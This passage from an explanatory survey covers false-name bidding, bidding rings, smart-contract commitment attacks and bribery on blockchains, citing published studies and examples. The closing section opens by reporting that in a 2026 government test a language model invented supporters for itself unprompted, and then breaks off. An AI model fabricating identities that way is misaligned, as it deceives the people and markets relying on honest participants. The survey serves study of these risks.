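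This example depends on particular values, and the auctioneer fares better under common distributions. Gafni and colleagues used computer algebra to calculate exact thresholds for a family of distributions that includes the uniform one. In every case they fully checked, honest bidding was an equilibrium once at least half of the bidders, on average, wanted a single item, and in many cases a smaller proportion was enough. The threshold tended to rise with the number of bidders, which surprised them, since one might expect competition to make false names less useful.

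These results describe when honest bidding can last among people who know the probabilities involved. They do not measure how many bidders cheat, and an auction of two identical items is far simpler than most auctions that allow bids on combinations of items.

Very cautious bidders would avoid the harmful attacks even without knowing the odds. Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies*, assume that a bidder compares two strategies only in situations where their payoffs differ, and prefers the one with the better worst case. Such a bidder makes its false bids add up to exactly what the items are worth to it. If they added up to more, some rival's bid could make it win at a loss, and if they added up to less, it could miss a profitable purchase. If everybody bids this way and bids come in discrete steps, VCG still gives the items to the bidders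 who value them most. But an agent has no reason to be so cautious if it can read its rivals' bids before submitting its own, as those who order transactions on a blockchain often can.

The loss of efficiency is also bounded when complementarity is moderate. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example in which a government sells two broadband licences. One firm values a single licence at $1 billion and the pair at $8 billion. Another values one licence at $4 billion and gains nothing from a second. The second firm bids $8 billion for each licence under a different name and wins both for $2 billion, so half of the possible value is lost.

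The first firm values a second licence seven times as much as its first. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta prove that if no bidder's value for an item can grow by more than a factor of α as the bidder acquires others, every VCG equilibrium achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the highest possible value. The guarantee holds if only one bidder uses false names, or if any number do but all of them keep to the same limit α in their bids and avoid bids that could lead to a loss.

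With an α of 2, VCG achieves at least a third of the possible value for any number of items, while no false-name-proof auction of ten items can guarantee more than about 18% across all kinds of bidders. A government that cares mainly about putting licences to good use might therefore prefer VCG and accept some cheating. The argument is weaker for a seller who needs the revenue, because revenue can still fall to zero. VCG's guarantee also fails when a bidder wants the pair or nothing, because α then has no upper limit.

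### Committing to be several players

Extra identities can also change what rivals do. For this, the rivals must see the identities before they act, and they must believe that each one will act for itself. Mazorra and Della Penna call this a Sybil commitment game. It has two stages:

1. Each principal decides how many identities to field and binds each of them to pursue its own payoff, for example by delegating its decisions to a smart contract or an AI agent.
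2. The identities learn how many players there are and play the game. Nobody can tell a Sybil from an independent player. Each principal then receives the total payoff of its identities minus what they cost.

The main example is a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each unit sold brings a profit of β minus total output, where β is the highest price any buyer would pay minus the cost of making a unit. If *n* identities each maximise their own profit, each produces β/(*n* + 1) and earns β²/(*n* + 1)².

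Suppose β is 10, an identity costs 0.001, and ten other identities are already in the market. A principal who fields *x* identities earns 100*x*/(*x* + 11)² − 0.001*x*, which is highest when *x* is 11.

| | Principal fields 1 identity | Principal fields 11 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Identities in the market | 11 | 21 |
| Profit per unit | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Principal's total output | 0.83 | 5.00 |
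| Output of each rival | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Principal's payoff | 0.69 | 2.26 |
| Payoff of each rival | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The principal earns less on each unit but sells six times as many. The rivals see 20 competitors instead of 10 and cut their production by almost half, which makes room for the principal's output. The lower price benefits buyers, but the sellers' combined profit drops from 7.6 to 4.3.

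Without the first stage, extra identities are not profitable in the same market, because rivals cannot react to them. A principal's profit depends only on the total output of all its identities, so eleven firms that together produce 5 units earn what one firm producing 5 units would earn, minus the cost of ten more identities. If rivals choose their output without seeing how many identities there are, each of them still produces 0.83. A principal who produced 5 units would then push total output above 13 and lose money on every unit.

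A firm can gain by committing to a large output before its competitors choose theirs. With these numbers, such a leader would also do best by producing 5 units, and each rival would respond with the same 0.45. Eleven identities therefore give a principal the leader's advantage in a market where everyone appears to move at the same time.

The commitment has to be genuine, because once the rivals have cut back to 0.45 each, the principal could raise its profit from 2.3 to about 7.4 by reducing its own output from 5 to about 2.7. Rivals who expected this would not cut back so far. The principal therefore gains from giving up control over its identities and letting them compete with one another. A smart contract that reliably enforces each identity's independence makes the attack more convincing.

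The advantage disappears if everyone does the same. When all eleven principals can choose how many identities to use, there is an equilibrium in which each uses 26 and earns about 0.006, compared with 0.69 if they had all stayed with one. As with the headcount reward, most of their remaining profit goes into paying for identities.

### What safety would require

The Cournot market is typical of a large class of games. Let *u*(*n*) be what each player earns when *n* identities play. A principal with one identity gains by adding a second whenever

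2*u*(*n* + 1) − 2*c* > *u*(*n*) − *c*.

When identities are free, a player gains from adding a second one unless one more player cuts everyone's payoff by at least half. In the Cournot market, a firm already gains from a second identity when there are two firms. Each earns 11.1, but a firm that appears as two earns 12.5 in total.

Mazorra and Della Penna turn this observation into a general limit in their Theorem 12. It covers games in which all players have the same bounded payoff function, each identity costs the same small amount (at most of order 1/*n*²), and a player earns at least as much from one large action as from the same action split into parts. If such a game is safe in the commitment setting, meaning that using a single identity is a dominant strategy for any number of players, then the players' total welfare in equilibrium is at most of order *n*/2ⁿ.

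If identities are free, safety requires *u*(2) to be at most half of *u*(1), *u*(3) at most half of *u*(2), and so on. After *n* − 1 steps, *u*(*n*) is at most *u*(1)/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the *n* players together earn at most *n* times that amount. For ten players, the limit is 10/512, or about 2%, of what one player could earn alone. When identities cost something, the same argument applies to payoffs minus that cost. The printed proof bounds welfare before subtracting the cost and leaves a term that shrinks more slowly than *n*/2ⁿ, so the limit is reliable for net welfare or for identities that cost almost nothing.

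Few useful schemes lose value that quickly as they grow. In the Cournot market, ten firms together earn about a third of a monopolist's profit, far above the 2% limit, so the market cannot be safe. The same is true of many games in which players split a common return in proportion to their contributions. Mazorra and Della Penna simulated an exchange that pools orders, executes them together and divides the proceeds this way. They found that a trader who profits from price differences between markets gains by committing to at least one extra identity.

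The limit is exact, because a reward rule that shrinks fast enough with the headcount reaches it. A designer who wants safety without giving up nearly all of the value has to drop one of the theorem's assumptions, and the most obvious candidate is that identities are cheap. In the Cournot market with ten rivals, an identity would have to cost about 0.49 before using only one became the best reply. But honest firms need an identity too, and if they also paid 0.49, they would keep about 0.21 each, the same as under the attack.

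## How a bidding ring works and how fake members undermine it

A bidding ring has to recruit members, choose the one who will bid, keep the others from bidding seriously, divide the common gain among its members and deter cheating. Extra identities threaten rings as well as honest schemes, because a ring that recruits strangers can't easily tell whether each member is a different person.

### Recruiting members and choosing a bidder

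Suppose Jana, Karl and Lena value an item at 10, 8 and 5, and the seller holds a second-price auction without a reserve price. If they compete, Jana wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If all three form a ring and only Jana bids, she pays nothing, so the ring saves 8.

A ring of Jana and Lena would gain nothing, because Karl's bid would still set the price at 8. Jana and Karl can lower the price to 5 and, splitting the gain equally, get 1.50 each. Admitting Lena raises the total gain to 8 and each share to 2.67, so Jana and Karl want her to join. Graham and Marshall (1987) prove in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* that if all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, a member's expected payoff rises with the size of the ring for a given reserve price. Ring members and auctioneers told them that rings invite anyone likely to compete, and that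 two rings at the same auction always merge.

Jana should bid, since the item is worth most to her. But the others don't know her value, and each of them might exaggerate their own to get the item cheaply. Many rings therefore hold a knockout, an internal auction that decides who gets the item.

The remaining members stay away or place bids that are meant to lose. In procurement, where the lowest price wins, a losing bid is a high one. *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (1993) describes a ring whose members apparently met to choose a serious bidder and its bid. Other members then often filed phony higher bids. These left a statistical trace, because the ranking of outsiders' bids depended on cost measures such as a firm's backlog of work, while the ranking of the ring's higher bids did not.

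Rings have good reason to hide, because a seller who suspects one will raise the reserve price. Suppose three bidders' values are drawn uniformly from 0 to 12 and the seller has no use for the item. By Graham and Marshall's formulas, the best reserve price is 6 if the three compete and about 7.56 if they form a ring. Each ring member then expects to gain 0.64, compared with 0.69 from competing at the lower reserve price. With uniformly drawn values, members of a ring that includes every bidder gain less than they would by competing whenever there are fewer than five of them and the seller knows about the ring.

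### Sharing the gain

Some rings avoid side payments because the payments leave evidence. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) shows that such a ring can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. In the example, all three bid the lowest amount allowed and the seller picks a winner at random. Jana expects to gain 3.33, Karl 2.67 and Lena 1.67, which is more than each would gain by competing. But Jana gets the item only a third of the time, so together they expect 7.67 instead of the 10 they would gain if she always won at that price.

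Identical bids are also conspicuous, and any member can cheat by bidding slightly more. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) reports that identical bidding became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century. Bidders who meet repeatedly can instead take turns, or keep a tally so that everyone wins about equally often, and they can punish a cheat by going back to competitive bidding for a while.

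A ring with side payments can give the item to the member who values it most. In Graham and Marshall's version, an outside organiser runs the ring in three steps:

1. The organiser pays every member the same fixed sum in advance.
2. Each member reports a value. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the seller's auction, and the others do not compete.
3. If the chosen member wins, she pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price, she also pays the organiser the difference.

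Jana pays the seller nothing and the organiser 8. She pays the same total as in an honest auction, and her report does not affect the advance payment, so reporting her true value is a dominant strategy. The organiser sets the advance payment at the ring's expected gain divided by the number of members. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 12, the second-highest of three values is 6 on average, so each member receives 2. The organiser makes money on this auction and loses it on others, breaking even on average.

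McAfee and McMillan's ring needs no such financier, because the winner pays the losers directly. With *n* members and no reserve price, a winner who reports *v* pays

*T*(*v*) = (*n* − 1) *F*(*v*)⁻ⁿ ∫₀ᵛ *x* *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ *f*(*x*) d*x*,

where *F* and *f* are the cumulative distribution and density of members' values. The losers share this equally. With evenly spread values, each of them receives *v*/(*n* + 1), so Jana pays 2.50 each to Karl and Lena.

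### Why first-price auctions make cheating more tempting

In a second-price auction, Jana can protect the ring by bidding her full 10, which costs her nothing extra. If Karl broke the agreement and outbid her, he would lose 2.

In a first-price auction, Jana pays what she bids, so the ring gains only if she bids low. If she bids 1, Karl can bid slightly more and gain almost 7, far more than his share of 2.67. To remove the temptation, she would have to bid about 8, which leaves the ring with almost nothing to share.

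Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, prove a version of this for rings that include only some of the bidders. A ring that can only recommend bids can eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. In a first-price auction, the winner must bid high enough to discourage the others, and another member must bid just below her to stop her from going lower. Investigators can look for these closely spaced bids.

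A ring that controls its members' bids can suppress competition in both first-price and second-price auctions. But a member may also bid through a stand-in whom the ring doesn't control. Marshall and Marx find that stand-ins reduce a ring's profits in first-price auctions but don't affect them in second-price auctions. Where anyone can open another account, every member can use one as a stand-in.

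First-price auctions also give bidders a reason to stay outside the ring. When a ring lowers its bid, an outsider may win an item they would otherwise have lost. In an ascending auction, the ring bids up to its highest member's value, so outsiders gain nothing from its presence.

Rings do form in first-price auctions, although Graham and Marshall thought the ones they knew of were rather unstable. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) examines school-milk contracts from the 1980s in Florida and Texas, where courts convicted firms of bid rigging. One ring divided the market among its members, while the other also paid members not to bid. Both arrangements were close to the best a ring could do, provided there were enough contracts to share.

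### A ring of stamp dealers

The most detailed record of a ring's internal dealings comes from eleven wholesale stamp dealers who colluded at auctions, mainly in New York, for at least 15 years. The ring collapsed in 1997 after a dealer outside it alerted the authorities. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) analyses a year of the ring's records, including knockout bids and side payments, for 1,781 lots.

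Before each sale, members sent sealed knockout bids to a taxi driver employed by the ring. He worked out who had won each lot, and he or another agent usually bid for the winner in the open auction, up to the winner's knockout bid. This made it easy to check that members kept to the agreement. The ring won 58% of the lots it bid on.

One lot at Sotheby's shows how members shared the gain. The ring bought it for $6,750, after four members had bid in the knockout.

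| Member | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

J had bid less than the auction price and received nothing. A received half of the first $750 above the price, up to B's bid, and G and B received a quarter each. A and G split the next $500, up to G's bid.

A higher losing bid brought a larger payment, so members bid more than the stamps were worth to them. Asker estimates that a typical member who valued a lot at $800 bid $877. The agent used the winning knockout bid as his limit, so he also overbid in the open auction. If an outsider valued the lot at $900 and nobody else valued it above $800, the outsider had to pay about $877 instead of $800. If the outsider valued it at $850, the ring bought it for more than it was worth to any member, and the outsider lost an auction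 they should have won.

Asker estimates the damage for lots on which exactly two members bid in the knockout. Sellers lost an average of $27 to $37 for each lot the ring won. Treating the knockout bids as true values would have put that loss at $74. Outsiders' losses, also divided by the number of lots the ring won, were about $10 from stamps going to the wrong buyer and a little over $20 from inflated prices. Outsiders therefore probably lost at least as much as sellers. These figures are less certain than the side payments because the records don't show how many outsiders bid.

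The ring also had members who cared little about stamps. Dealer D testified that he aimed to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps". D and G each collected more than $21,000 in net side payments over the year. In the two-member knockouts, the three weakest bidders received about four-fifths of the ring's estimated gain. The ring had expelled an early member who seemed interested only in side payments, but it kept these three. Asker suggests that an expelled member might have gone to the authorities.

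### Enrolling twice

D had to be a real dealer with a single place in the ring. In a ring that recruits anonymous accounts, a member can hold several places. If Jana, Karl and Lena split their gain of 8 equally, each receives 2.67. If Lena also enrols under a second name, the gain is split into four shares of 2, so she receives 4 while Jana and Karl receive 2 each.

Other ways of sharing the gain have the same weakness. In a nested knockout, for example, rings form within rings so that stronger bidders get more. Graham and Marshall show that if members know each other's values, the nested knockout pays each member their Shapley value, the average amount they add to the group. In the example, all three members split the gain from the first 5 units of value equally, Jana and Karl split the next 3, and Jana gets the last 2. Someone who places no value on the item no longer gets a share, but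 an invented member can claim to value it.

| How the ring shares | Lena's gain under one name | Under two names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the gain | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Identical bids, random winner | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Nested knockout, second name also claims a value of 5 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Organiser pays members in advance | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Winner pays the losers | 2.50 | 4.00 |

The last two rows assume values spread evenly between 0 and 12. With advance payments, the organiser believes there are four independent members, expects the second-highest value to average 7.2, and pays each name 1.80. But Lena's second name reports a value of zero, so the organiser still collects only 6 on average and loses 1.2 per auction.

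The stamp dealers' rule offered some protection against fake members, because a dealer was paid only for bids above the auction price, and any such bid might win the lot. But a dealer could still gain by bidding under a second name. If B had entered another bid of $7,500 this way, B would have received a total of $250 instead of $187.50.

Jana and Karl can also enrol twice. If each name costs 0.1 and the ring splits its gain equally among the enrolled names, its members have the same incentive to add names as participants in a reward split by headcount. In equilibrium, each of the three uses about 18 names, and together they spend about 5.3 of their 8 units on names. The seller could also join under invented names and recover part of the lost revenue.

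In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra and Della Penna argue that no efficient ring can be Sybil-proof if it doesn't know how many members it has. Efficient here means that the member with the highest value gets the item and the members share the entire gain. If each loser receives *V*(*n*) in a ring of *n* names, a losing member benefits from a second name whenever

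2*V*(*n* + 1) > *V*(*n*).

The total gain cannot exceed the highest value anyone might place on the item. In a large ring the gain is already close to that limit, so adding another name increases it by almost nothing but still brings in a full share. The argument therefore requires a large enough ring. With evenly spread values, *V*(*n*) is *v*/(*n* + 1), and a second name is profitable even in a ring of two.

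### Rings that survive fake members

Mazorra and Della Penna propose that the ring pass only a fraction *l* of the winner's payment to the losing names and destroy the rest. If *l* is 1, this is the efficient ring. If *l* is 0, a fake member earns nothing, but the members do no better on average than if they had competed. The winner's payment must change with *l* so that members still report their true values. With evenly spread values, the payment is *v*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *l*).

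The amount the ring must destroy depends on its size. A member who places almost no value on the item never wins and only collects loser payments. To keep such a member from gaining by adding a fake name, each additional name must at least halve the payment per loser, as in a game with free identities. With evenly spread values, a ring of two can pay out everything, giving the loser *v*/3. A ring of three can then pay each loser *v*/6, and a ring of four *v*/12.

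In the ring of three, Jana pays 5.56. Karl and Lena receive 1.67 each, and the ring destroys the remaining 2.22. If Lena adds a second name, each losing name receives 0.83, so she still collects 1.67 in total.

Mazorra and Della Penna state in Proposition 10, with only a sketch of a proof, that some Sybil-proof rings are profitable, meaning that their members together earn more than they would by competing. The result holds in this example. The table shows the members' expected combined profit in an auction without a reserve price, with values spread evenly between 0 and 12.

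| Bidders, all in the ring | If they compete | Sybil-proof ring | Efficient ring with known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 10.9 |

A ring of three that has to guard against fake members still keeps two-thirds of the gain from collusion, but a ring of ten keeps only 1% to 2%, so it is hardly worth organising. Without fake members, larger rings are more profitable, which is why rings usually welcome newcomers. If identities are easy to create, a ring open to strangers loses most of that advantage.

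The members must also trust the ring to destroy the money, although they would all prefer to share it once the auction is over. A smart contract can destroy it automatically. Rings whose members can recognise one another don't need to destroy any money. The stamp dealers' membership barely changed after the first five years, and they could share their whole gain without worrying that one dealer was posing as two. Easily created identities are therefore most damaging to large rings of strangers, while small rings and rings of acquaintances can remain profitable.

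## How smart contracts and bribed mediators help coalitions form

The stamp dealers held their ring together through years of acquaintance and a taxi driver who collected their bids. Strangers can use a smart contract instead, because it can hold the money and carry out the agreed bids even if a member changes their mind.

The same kind of contract that makes honest cooperation possible also lets bidding rings form. If the two spouses in the divorce example of Kalai and colleagues were bidders, and cooperating meant bidding next to nothing, their flexible lawyers would form a bidding ring. Everyone who signed would gain at the seller's expense.

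### A ring that one bidder can start alone

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show how a single bidder could form a bidding ring by publishing a contract. The term "Stackelberg attack" comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm commits before its rivals choose.

Suppose a seller has two identical items, and three bidders want one each. Mira values an item at 10, Noel at 8 and Olga at 6, and they all know these values. In a first-price auction, Mira and Noel bid just above 6, because Olga won't go higher. Mira gains 4, Noel gains 2, Olga gains nothing and the seller collects about 12. The attack changes this in four steps:

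1. Mira publishes a contract that will bid 2 cents for her if Noel and Olga both bind themselves to bid 1 cent. Otherwise it will bid just above 6, as she would have done anyway.
2. Noel and Olga read the contract and decide whether to publish matching ones.
3. If both do, Mira is certain to win an item with her 2 cents. Noel and Olga have made equal bids, so the auction draws lots between them for the other item.
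4. If either refuses, the contracts fall back on the ordinary bids.

Olga joins because an even chance of an item is worth 3 to her and she would gain nothing in the auction. Noel also joins, because his even chance is worth 4 and he would gain only 2 in the auction. Mira's gain rises from 4 to 10. The seller receives 3 cents instead of 12. The buyers' combined gain rises from 6 to 17 on average, although Olga sometimes gets an item that Noel values more.

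Nobody had to meet or make a side payment. Mira also risks very little, since she still takes part in the ordinary auction if the others overlook her contract. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, an informal account by Landis and Schwartzbach, points out that this makes the attack unusually robust.

Noel's decision depends on how close the values are. If Olga valued an item at only 3, Noel would refuse the lottery, because he would gain 5 in the auction and could expect only 4 from the lottery.

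A bidder can also use the contract as a threat. Suppose Mira, Noel and Olga value an item at 9, 6 and 3, and Olga publishes first. Her contract will bid just above 6 if the others refuse the lottery. She would then pay about 6 for an item worth 3 to her, so the others believe the threat only because the contract is binding. If they refuse, Noel gets nothing and Mira gains only 3. In the lottery, Noel can expect 3 and Mira 4.5, so both comply. Landis and Schwartzbach describe the attack as good for all the buyers, but in this example, which is theirs with the values multiplied by twelve, Mira does worse than the 6 she would have gained without any contracts.

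### When bidders would join

In a larger auction, *n* bidders compete for *m* items. The leader can promise free items to *k* bidders, including herself, and leave the other *m* − *k* items to a lottery among the remaining *n* − *k* bidders. Let *p* be the highest value among those who would lose the ordinary auction, which is also roughly what its winners would pay. A bidder with value *v* prefers the lottery if

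*v*(*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) > *v* − *p*,

which is the same as *v*/*p* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*). With three bidders, two items and a free item only for the leader, the right-hand side is 2. The attack then works whenever the highest value is less than twice the lowest.

The free items let the attack work even when some bidders stay out of the lottery. The leader can give these items to bidders with very high values, who would rather pay than gamble. Landis and Schwartzbach also use them to model bidders who haven't noticed the contract and bid as usual. The number of such bidders can be a large fraction of *m*, as long as some items remain for the lottery.

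Landis and Schwartzbach state that the condition is almost certain to hold in large auctions if the number of bidders does not exceed the number of items by too large a margin. For a Pareto distribution, where most values are small and a few are very large, they give a limit on this margin that approaches 69% as very large values become rarer. For values spread evenly from zero upwards, the limit they give is 53%.

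The figure of 53% is doubtful. Suppose 150 bidders with values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 150 compete for 100 items. The proof sets aside 69% of the items, so the leader promises free ones to the 69 highest bidders. The highest remaining bidder has a value of 81 and would pay 50 in the auction, for a gain of 31. The lottery offers 31 items to 81 bidders, so it is also worth 81 × 31/81 = 31 to this bidder. If the values are random, the condition therefore holds only about half of the time, though a leader who knows the values can try other numbers of free items. If everyone's value were 100 higher, this bidder would still gain 31 from the auction, but the lottery would be worth 69. The attack is therefore much more reliable when even the lowest bidders value the item highly.

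The attack works on first-price auctions, second-price auctions and EIP-1559, the fee rule that Ethereum has used since 2021. Under EIP-1559, every user pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and can add a tip for the block producer, who chooses and orders the transactions in the next block. The network adjusts the base fee so that blocks are half full on average. Users have to outbid one another with tips only when a block is full, so the attack matters only then, and the producer loses only the tips. Earlier proofs that EIP-1559 resists private deals between users and producers assume that users cannot bind themselves by contract.

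Risk-averse bidders may also refuse a lottery that is better on average. The calculation assumes one entry per bidder, but entering under extra names would improve a bidder's odds, as in any ring that picks its winner at random.

### Side contracts and the advantage of going first

A side contract is one that participants add to a protocol from outside, without changing its rules. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this by adding a stage before the game in which players publish contracts one after another. With one contract, the result is the same as in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits first. With two, a player can commit to a rule that reacts to what the other player does. Finding the best contract is computationally infeasible in general.

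The order in which players publish their commitments can decide who wins. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* illustrates this with two diplomats, Alice and Boris. Boris programs a doomsday machine to destroy the world unless Alice gives him her sandwich, and she hands it over. The next day, Alice acts first and programs her computer to lock up her sandwich if Boris makes such a threat. His threat could now only end in disaster for both of them, so he doesn't make it.

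Alice's program is an absolute commitment, which its owner cannot revoke and which can depend on the content of other people's commitments. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), also by Landis and Schwartzbach, examines two subtly different escrow contracts, only one of which is open to a side-contract attack. Landis and Schwartzbach know of an efficient way to compute the outcome when two players commit and each sees every earlier move. In general, however, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A designer may be able to check a two-party sale this way, but probably not an arbitrary protocol with many participants.

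Other researchers have found similar attacks elsewhere in blockchain systems. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, Hajjar (2024) considers people who supply funds to an automated exchange. They put pressure on those who set its fees by using a contract and the possibility of copying the exchange's code to start a rival. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) finds commitments that would earn some participants more than following Ethereum's rules would. It assumes the attacker commits first, and leaves open what happens if everyone can commit.

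### When the mediator joins the coalition

Mira's attack has a weakness that Landis and Schwartzbach acknowledged in a grant proposal, *Stackelberg attacks and Miner Extractable Value*. Their model leaves out the block producer, who would lose the tips and could keep the contracts off the blockchain. The producer therefore moves first in practice. Bidders could publish their contracts on another blockchain, but Landis and Schwartzbach suspected that the producer would still have the advantage.

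Block producers can also profit from users by choosing, ordering and inserting transactions. The profit available this way is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. In a sandwich attack, for example, a producer sees a large purchase coming on an automated exchange and knows it will raise the price. The producer buys first, lets the customer pay the higher price, and then sells.

Competition between producers offers customers some protection, since a customer who dislikes one producer's terms can wait for the next block. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), another paper by Landis and Schwartzbach, shows how contracts could remove this protection by letting the producers form a ring of sellers. The next producer publishes a threat to later producers. If they commit to charging exorbitant prices, customers have nowhere else to go and the first producer can charge a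 monopoly price. If they refuse, the first producer will serve customers without extracting any MEV, which leaves less for the others.

A mediator can also sell its help to one participant. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers who meet at a junction and follow a traffic light. Each can go fast, go cautiously or stop. The light picks one of four outcomes at random and signals to both drivers what to do.

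| Outcome | Probability | First driver's payoff | Second driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goes fast, second stops | 1/3 | 7 | 2 |
| First stops, second goes fast | 1/3 | 2 | 7 |
| First goes cautiously, second stops | 1/6 | 6 | 2 |
| First stops, second goes cautiously | 1/6 | 2 | 6 |

When the mediator runs the light honestly, each driver earns 4.33 on average. If the first driver bribes the mediator to choose the top row every time, that driver earns 7 before paying the bribe and the other earns 2. The first driver gains from any bribe of less than 2.67 per round. Sun and colleagues put the mediator's possible profit at about 2.

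When the other car goes fast, the second driver does best by stopping, which brings 2, compared with 1 for going cautiously and 0 for going fast. The driver who goes fast would also earn less by doing anything else, so the corrupt arrangement is self-enforcing. The honest arrangement is not, because a driver whom the light tells to go cautiously while the other stops could earn 7 instead of 6 by going fast. Sun and colleagues discuss one remedy, in which the drivers commit to losing more than 1 unit if they disobey. This would make the drivers follow the light's instructions, but it would not prevent the light from being corrupted.

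A single result can't prove bribery, since an honest light also picks the top row a third of the time. An honest light would pick it five times in a row only once in 243 tries, so a bribed mediator trying to avoid detection would favour the briber less often. Bribery is even harder to detect when the mediator passes on private information. If agents let a mediator confirm which program each of them runs, a dishonest agent can pay for a false report, and Sun and colleagues argue that no single agent could prove the deception.

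Ethereum's block builders are real mediators in a similar position. These specialised firms assemble most of the contents of a block and hold sealed first-price auctions among searchers, who are traders looking for maximal extractable value. Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, point out that Ethereum's rules don't force a builder to honour the result. The builder sees every bid and the trade behind it, so it can copy the winning trade and keep the profit.

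The risk that a builder will copy a searcher's trade can raise bids even if no copying occurs. For example, a searcher might normally bid 70 for a trade worth 100 to it. If the builder could make 90 by copying the trade, a bid of 90 removes the incentive to copy and guarantees the searcher a profit of 10. A bid of 70 yields a profit of 30 if the builder is honest and nothing otherwise. The searcher therefore does better to bid 90 if the probability of cheating is above two-thirds, and the builder then collects an extra 20.

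Adadurov and colleagues used data on past auctions to estimate how much a dishonest builder could gain. Searchers already bid away nearly all the profit from sandwich attacks, so a builder would gain little by copying these attacks. Liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral) and some kinds of arbitrage leave much more for the builder to take. The estimates don't measure how often builders actually cheat. A builder could also show the bids to an allied searcher, which would come closest to the bribed traffic light. Adadurov and colleagues mention this but do not analyse it.

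### Evidence from live blockchains

The Stackelberg attack on auctions remains theoretical. In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, Landis and Schwartzbach write that such attacks "cannot credibly be implemented today". Ethereum users have to state a fixed tip and cannot make it depend on what a contract contains. Contracts also have difficulty checking which other contracts exist, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Contracts could get around this last problem by checking for an exact copy of an agreed program. Landis and Schwartzbach add that the attacks would be so profitable that someone would probably have used them already if they worked.

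They also worried that blockchains might acquire the missing capabilities later. Something similar has already happened with bribery, because Ethereum upgrades in March 2024 and May 2025 made it easier for a contract to check the signed votes of validators, who put up deposits and decide which blocks count. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) used these features to build three working bribery contracts in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* A briber deposits money and specifies an action, such as voting for a particular block. A validator submits proof of having done it, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Neither side has to trust the other, and the validators do nothing for which Ethereum would confiscate their deposits.

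One contract buys validators' votes to remove a block that the network has already accepted. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate that the bribes would cost less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, because each bribe only has to exceed what a validator earns by voting honestly. The low cost depends on many validators being willing to take bribes. By the researchers' formula, a briber with 10% of all deposits would need validators with about 48% of the remaining deposits to accept. In this attack, the briber must also produce the next two blocks.

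Another contract pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the votes. In Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' model, the best offer is 9.23 ether, or about $34,000, per validator. However, a validator could take the money, move the deposit to a new address and rejoin, so identities that are easy to create can defeat a briber as well as a bidding ring. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying in instalments for as long as the withdrawn deposit stays where it is, but they did not build this version. Their contracts are prototypes, and they report no use of them against Ethereum.

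People use smart contracts to buy votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites active marketplaces such as Votium as evidence that contracts can carry out and verify these deals. It also notes that a briber needs to reach more people when tokens are widely spread. A marketplace makes this easier because the briber can post one offer to everyone.

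The closest live parallel to a bidding ring is on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on top of Ethereum. Since April 2025, its Timeboost system has held sealed-bid second-price auctions for the right to use an express lane for one minute at a time, while other transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025, since extended with data to April 2026) examined almost 495,000 of these auctions. Three firms won 99.74% of them. Selini Capital and Wintermute are trading firms, and Kairos resells access to the lane.

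Selini and Wintermute used to bid against each other regularly. In February 2026, both began sending much of their trading through Kairos, which had opened dedicated lanes for their kind of business. Kairos then won about 91% of the rounds. The average price fell from roughly $10–30 per round to $5.65, even though the winning bids remained much higher. The winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, so the price falls when the strongest rivals stop bidding against each other, whatever their reason.

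The trading firms may also have an innocent reason to use Kairos, since paying it for each transaction may be cheaper than buying the whole minute. Winners on average used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks in their minute. Messias and Ferreira Torres write that Timeboost "allows for collusion", but they do not show that the firms agreed to lower the price. The firms pay Kairos outside the blockchain, so the public record does not show how they divide the savings.

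Messias and Ferreira Torres consider limiting how often one bidder can win, but warn that a firm could get around the limit by bidding under several names.

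## Fake identities in AI agent tests and live agent markets

Theory can show that a fake identity would benefit its creator under a given rule, but not whether it would deceive AI agents or whether anyone would bother to create it. The evidence on both questions dates from 2026. Two groups of researchers planted fake or hostile participants among language models, several other groups searched the public records of live platforms, and in one government test a model invented supporters for itself without being told to.

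### A used-car market with fake sellers

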